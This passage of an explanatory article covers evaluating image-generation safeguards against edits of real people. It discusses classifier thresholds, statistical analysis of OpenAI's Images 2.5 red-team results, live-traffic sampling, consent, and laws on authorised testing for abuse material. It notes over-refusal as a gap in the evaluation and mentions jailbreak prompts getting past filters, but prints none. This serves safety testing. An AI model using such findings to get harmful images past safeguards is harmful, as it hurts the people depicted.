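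Some comparisons need many more volunteers than others. A developer can use the same 300 people to test photos, cartoons, sunglasses and group shots, but needs different people for each skin tone and usually for each age group. With six skin tones and four age groups, testing 300 people in every combination would take 7,200 volunteers. A developer could recruit fewer by seeking 300 for each skin tone and 300 for each age group, then adding people from combinations where it has reason to expect problems, such as teenage girls with dark skin.

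### Choosing a threshold from the costs

Running the classifier by itself gives a score for every picture, so the developer can see which pictures any given threshold would have flagged. To choose a threshold, the developer has to decide how much worse a miss is than a false alarm.

In the invented example at the start, 200 of a service's 1,000 uploads showed a real person. A threshold of 0.5 led to 10 misses and 40 false alarms, and a threshold of 0.8 to 40 misses and 8 false alarms. The table below counts each false alarm as 1 point and varies the points for a miss. The last two rows apply the same error rates to traffic in which only 20 uploads show a real person.

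| Uploads showing a real person | Cost of a miss | Total cost at 0.5 | Total cost at 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1 | 50 | 48 |
| 200 | 10 | 140 | 408 |
| 20 | 10 | 59 | 50 |
| 20 | 100 | 149 | 410 |

If a miss and a false alarm are equally bad, the two thresholds perform almost equally well. If a miss is ten times as bad, the lower threshold is much better when real people are common, but worse when they are rare, because its false alarms outweigh the few extra people it catches. A developer that chooses its threshold on a test set full of real people could therefore choose the wrong one for its actual users.

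There is also a rule for single uploads. Let p be the probability that the picture shows a real person, M the cost of a miss and F the cost of a false alarm. Flagging the picture is worthwhile if p × M is greater than (1 − p) × F, which means

p > F / (F + M)

If a miss is ten times as bad as a false alarm, the service should flag any picture with a probability above 1/11, or about 9%, of showing a real person. But a classifier's score isn't necessarily a probability, so the developer has to check the scores on pictures that resemble its traffic. For example, roughly 30% of the pictures that score about 0.3 should show a real person.

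How much harm each error does also depends on the request. For the lingerie edit, a miss might be 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm, so the service would flag any picture with more than about a 0.1% chance of showing a real person. That would include nearly every upload with a figure in it, so the service may as well refuse all such edits. For brightening a photo, neither error does much harm.

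Developers must judge whether preventing one miss is worth 10 false alarms or 1,000, because no measurement can settle it. They are weighing the interests of different people, since a false alarm inconveniences the user and a miss can harm the person in the picture. If a developer publishes its ratio, others can at least dispute it.

### The Images 2.5 evaluation

OpenAI's evaluation of ChatGPT Images 2.5, published in September 2026, is a useful example of a test of the whole service. OpenAI designed a fixed set of prompts to produce forbidden images in every safety category it tracks. It used the same prompts for two new models and for Images 2.0, and sorted the results into three outcomes. These are the figures for the larger new model:

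| Outcome | Images 2.0 | Images 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Safe image | 75.2% | 77.0% |
| Blocked, no image shown | 23.1% | 21.9% |
| Harmful image gets past the safeguards | 1.64% | 1.09% |

Counting safe images separately from filter blocks helps explain how the protection works. With sexual prompts, the new model produced a safe image only 10.4% of the time, and the filters blocked 89.1%. With political prompts, 90.4% of the results were safe images, so a broken filter would do far less damage there than with sexual prompts.

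The rate of harmful images fell by a third, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. OpenAI used McNemar's test, which suits this design because both models received the same prompts. The test uses only the prompts where just one of the two models showed a harmful image, to determine whether the split between the models is more lopsided than coin flips would often produce.

OpenAI doesn't give the number of prompts, but the percentages fit a set of about 2,200, with 36 harmful images from Images 2.0 and 24 from Images 2.5. (They also fit about 2,560 prompts, with 42 and 28.) The result of the test then depends on how many prompts defeated both models:

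| Defeated both | Only Images 2.0 | Only Images 2.5 | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 36 | 24 | 0.155 |
| 12 | 24 | 12 | 0.065 |
| 20 | 16 | 4 | 0.012 |

The p-value is the chance of a split at least this uneven if the models were equally safe, and OpenAI counted values below 0.05 as significant. Its result was above 0.05, so at least ten prompts must have got past the new model but not the old one. An upgrade can evidently fail on prompts that the previous model handled safely, even when the overall rate improves.

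The models may still differ in safety, even though the difference wasn't statistically significant. With twice as many prompts and the same rates, the p-value would have been about 0.04 or lower. In the smaller categories, a significant result was close to impossible. The sexual category seems to have had about 193 prompts, with four harmful images from Images 2.0 and one from Images 2.5. To get a p-value below 0.05, McNemar's test needs at least six prompts where only one model produced a harmful image, and it must be the same model each time. Even a fall from 2.07% to 0.52% can't reach significance with so few harmful images.

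Some of the significant results may be due to chance. OpenAI made about 60 comparisons with Images 2.0 and didn't adjust for that number. At a significance threshold of 0.05, up to three of 60 would look significant by chance if nothing had changed. OpenAI marked 12 as significant, so most of them are probably real.

OpenAI also warns that its automated labels may contain errors, which matter more when harmful images are this rare. If the grader mislabeled 0.5% of 2,200 results as harmful, that would add 11 false cases, almost as many as the gap between the models. Human reviewers should check every result the grader labels harmful, plus a random sample of the rest.

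A fixed set of test prompts allows fair comparisons between models, but it becomes less useful once the developer starts fixing the failures it reveals. The next model may improve on those prompts but not on others. Withholding part of the set from the team that trains the filters would help, as would adding new prompts for each release.

A larger gap in the evaluation is that it contains no permitted requests, so a service that blocked everything would get 0% in the last row. OpenAI measured over-refusal for its 2025 image tool, but the card for Images 2.5 has no equivalent. It therefore can't show whether the lower rate of harmful images came with more refusals of harmless requests, such as one for a navy suit.

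### What the "Other" category hides

The Images 2.5 results don't include a separate rate for real people. OpenAI counts fabricated or compromising pictures of them in "Other", the mixed category described earlier, which also includes image-based requests. The larger new model's rate in that category is 1.64%, which is consistent with about 15 harmful images from 914 prompts.

Nothing in the card shows how many of the 914 prompts concerned real people, or how many of the 15 harmful images did. The possibilities are very far apart:

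| Prompts about real people | Miss rate if all 15 failures concerned them | Miss rate still possible if none did |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 30% | 5.8% |
| 200 | 7.5% | 1.5% |
| 600 | 2.5% | 0.5% |

The last column uses the same calculation as for the 300 volunteers. Even the best possible result would leave a lot of doubt if the set contained only 50 such prompts.

The category also mixes subjects with methods. A jailbreak attempt can target a religious figure or a colleague, and an image-based request can contain a photo of anyone. OpenAI may also have counted a request to undress a real woman under "Sexual" and a request for a fake image of a minister's arrest under "Political". To find the miss rate for real people, OpenAI would have to mark every prompt that involves a real person, whatever its category, and separate prompts with an uploaded photo from text-only prompts.

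The figures have aged quickly too. OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page already lists a system card for Images 2.6.

### Sampling live traffic

The last step is to check a sample of real uploads, because these include images the test set's makers did not think of, such as screenshots of video calls, scanned passports and photos of television screens.

OpenAI did this for a related tool, a classifier for child sexual abuse material that it released in November 2026, free to vetted organisations. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026), OpenAI estimated that on user uploads the classifier would flag 48% fewer images than its existing tool and find about as many abusive ones. That would nearly double the precision. For example, if the old tool flagged 1,000 images and 100 were abusive, the new one would flag 520 and still find about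 100, so precision would rise from 10% to about 19%.

Results from the classifier's first outside users depended on the setting. At the AI company fal, reviewers confirmed 72% of the high-confidence flags as previously unknown abuse material. At invideo AI, one flagged case in four led to a ban. These figures aren't directly comparable, because the companies have different users and one figure counts confirmed material while the other counts bans. At SafetyKit, the classifier caught 90% of cases involving drawings or animations that sexualise children, which is encouraging for checks that must handle stylised images.

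Reviewing the flagged uploads gives the precision but can't reveal what the check missed. For that, someone has to look at uploads without a flag. Suppose a real-person check processes a million uploads and flags 300,000. Reviewers look at 1,000 of the flagged pictures and find that 900 show a photorealistic person, which suggests 270,000 correct flags. They also look at 2,000 of the 700,000 unflagged pictures and find ten people, which suggests 3,500 misses. The estimated recall is then

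270,000 / (270,000 + 3,500) = 98.7%

There were only ten misses, so the true recall could be from about 97.7% to 99.4%, even ignoring the uncertainty in the flagged sample. Sampling more pictures with scores just below the threshold would give a better estimate for the same work, provided the developer weights them correctly afterwards.

Reviewers usually can't tell whether a photographed person exists or has agreed to the edit, so live sampling works best for appearance and apparent age. Live sampling also requires staff to look at private photos of people who never used the service. A developer can limit this by using a small sample and deleting each picture after review, while keeping its label and score.

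### Whose faces to use

Consenting adults are the best subjects for most of the test, but their consent has to be specific. Someone who agrees to appear in a face detection dataset hasn't agreed to let testers try to undress her in a photo. She needs to know which edits the testers will attempt, who will see the results, when the testers will delete them and how she can withdraw. The Reuters reporters solved this simply by using photos of themselves and one another.

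Testing with generated people avoids the problem of consent, and Grebe and colleagues used them for VETO's tests so that defamatory edits wouldn't harm anyone. But a generated face can't show whether a filter recognises public figures. It may also be sharper and better lit than a face in a holiday photo, or carry traces of its generator that the classifier has learned to detect. If the service applies looser rules to invented people, allowing an edit of a generated face may be the correct result. The developer can find out how far to trust tests with generated people by comparing how the service handles harmless requests for them and for volunteers.

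Relying on stand-ins is a problem in research on abusive images generally. Mai and colleagues describe how researchers use consenting adults in place of victims, and adult nudity or ordinary pictures of children in place of abuse material. They warn that models may represent the real material differently, so good results on stand-ins could lead researchers to overstate how well their tools work or miss important failures.

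When testing with photos of public figures, a developer can often stop the service before it generates an image. A tester can upload a photo of a president with a sexual request, for example, and check whether the input filters block it. Testing the output filter requires finished pictures, which should show consenting adults instead.

The same approach works for children. The developer can read the classifier's label for an ordinary photo without asking for an edit. Outsiders testing a service that bans all edits of children can ask for a different hair colour, which is harmless even if the ban fails. Adults can also consent to the use of their own childhood photos, but testers should use those only with harmless requests.

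### What the law lets testers do

Some questions can't be answered this way, including whether determined users could get a service to produce sexual images of children. A tester who tries it may commit a serious crime. The UK Government's November 2025 *Crime and Policing Bill Supplementary Delegated Powers Memorandum* acknowledged that the law blocked companies from testing for this material, or exposed them to significant legal risk. As a result, developers couldn't identify when their safeguards failed.

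Section 111 of the Crime and Policing Act 2026 is meant to fix this. It lets the government create a defence for people it authorises to test whether a technology can produce prohibited material, including sexual images of children, extreme pornography and intimate images of adults made without consent. The government can attach conditions to an authorisation, charge fees for it and withdraw it, and can make breaking the conditions an offence punishable by a fine. The *Crime and Policing Act 2026 child sexual abuse material factsheet* adds that the government can allow organisations to possess generators made for abuse images to study what those generators can do.

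The section has been in force since June, but it only gives the government the power to set up the defence. Mai and colleagues reported in November that the defence wasn't yet operational, and British developers can't rely on it until it is. An expert group is supposed to work out how to protect sensitive data, prevent leaks and support testers who find the work distressing, according to PublicTechnology's *New laws aim to tackle AI-generated child abuse material* (2025).

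The United States has no comparable defence. Federal law punishes only the distribution of intimate images of adults, which leaves some room for private tests, but state laws vary. Mai and colleagues found no exemption that would let even an approved organisation test whether a system can produce sexual images of children.

A developer should still test its real-person check despite these barriers. Most of the plan uses clothed adults who have consented, and English law on intimate images of adults applies only when consent is missing. The legal problem affects a small part of the test, although that part covers the most serious harm.

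### What a developer should publish

Developers of child safety classifiers have published very little about how well they work. *OpenAI's Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety* (Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues, 2026) says platforms depend on fewer than a handful of opaque classifiers, whose makers were reluctant to be the first to publish. Tech Policy Press' *Why AI Model Cards Are an Urgent Necessity for Child Safety* attributes the lack of published results to a small market with few buyers, in which companies gain little from rigorous public analysis. It suggests that developers report results for photographs and AI-generated images separately.

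The model card that OpenAI (2026) published for its new classifier goes much further than its documents on image generators. It has sections on offline tests, demographic performance, precision on live traffic, partners' results, the choice of the final version and known limitations. A developer could report on a real-person check in the same way, with fewer legal obstacles, since the test pictures are mostly ordinary photos. The report should contain:

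- the labeling rules, with examples of borderline pictures
- the number of people and pictures in each group, and how the developer recruited or generated them
- the full confusion matrix for the classifier, at the threshold the service uses and at a few others
- the outcomes of harmless and prohibited requests through the whole service, as counts, with a separate result for uploads that show real people
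- the same results by skin tone, sex and age, and for drawings, covered faces, groups and later edits
- estimates from live traffic, with their uncertainty
- the date, the versions tested and the routes into the service that the test covered.

Counts matter because they let readers calculate the uncertainty in a result directly. The Images 2.5 results give rounded percentages without counts, so readers have to infer the size of the test from the percentages.

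Publishing everything, including the prompts that succeeded, would help people get around the check. Mai and colleagues point out that software companies usually tell the affected developer first and publish such findings after a fix, but no central body coordinates this for generative AI, and the operator of a nudification site does not want to fix anything. For a mainstream image service, the usual procedure should still work. The developer can publish the failure rate for cartoons immediately, give the prompts to outside auditors, and release examples once they no longer work.
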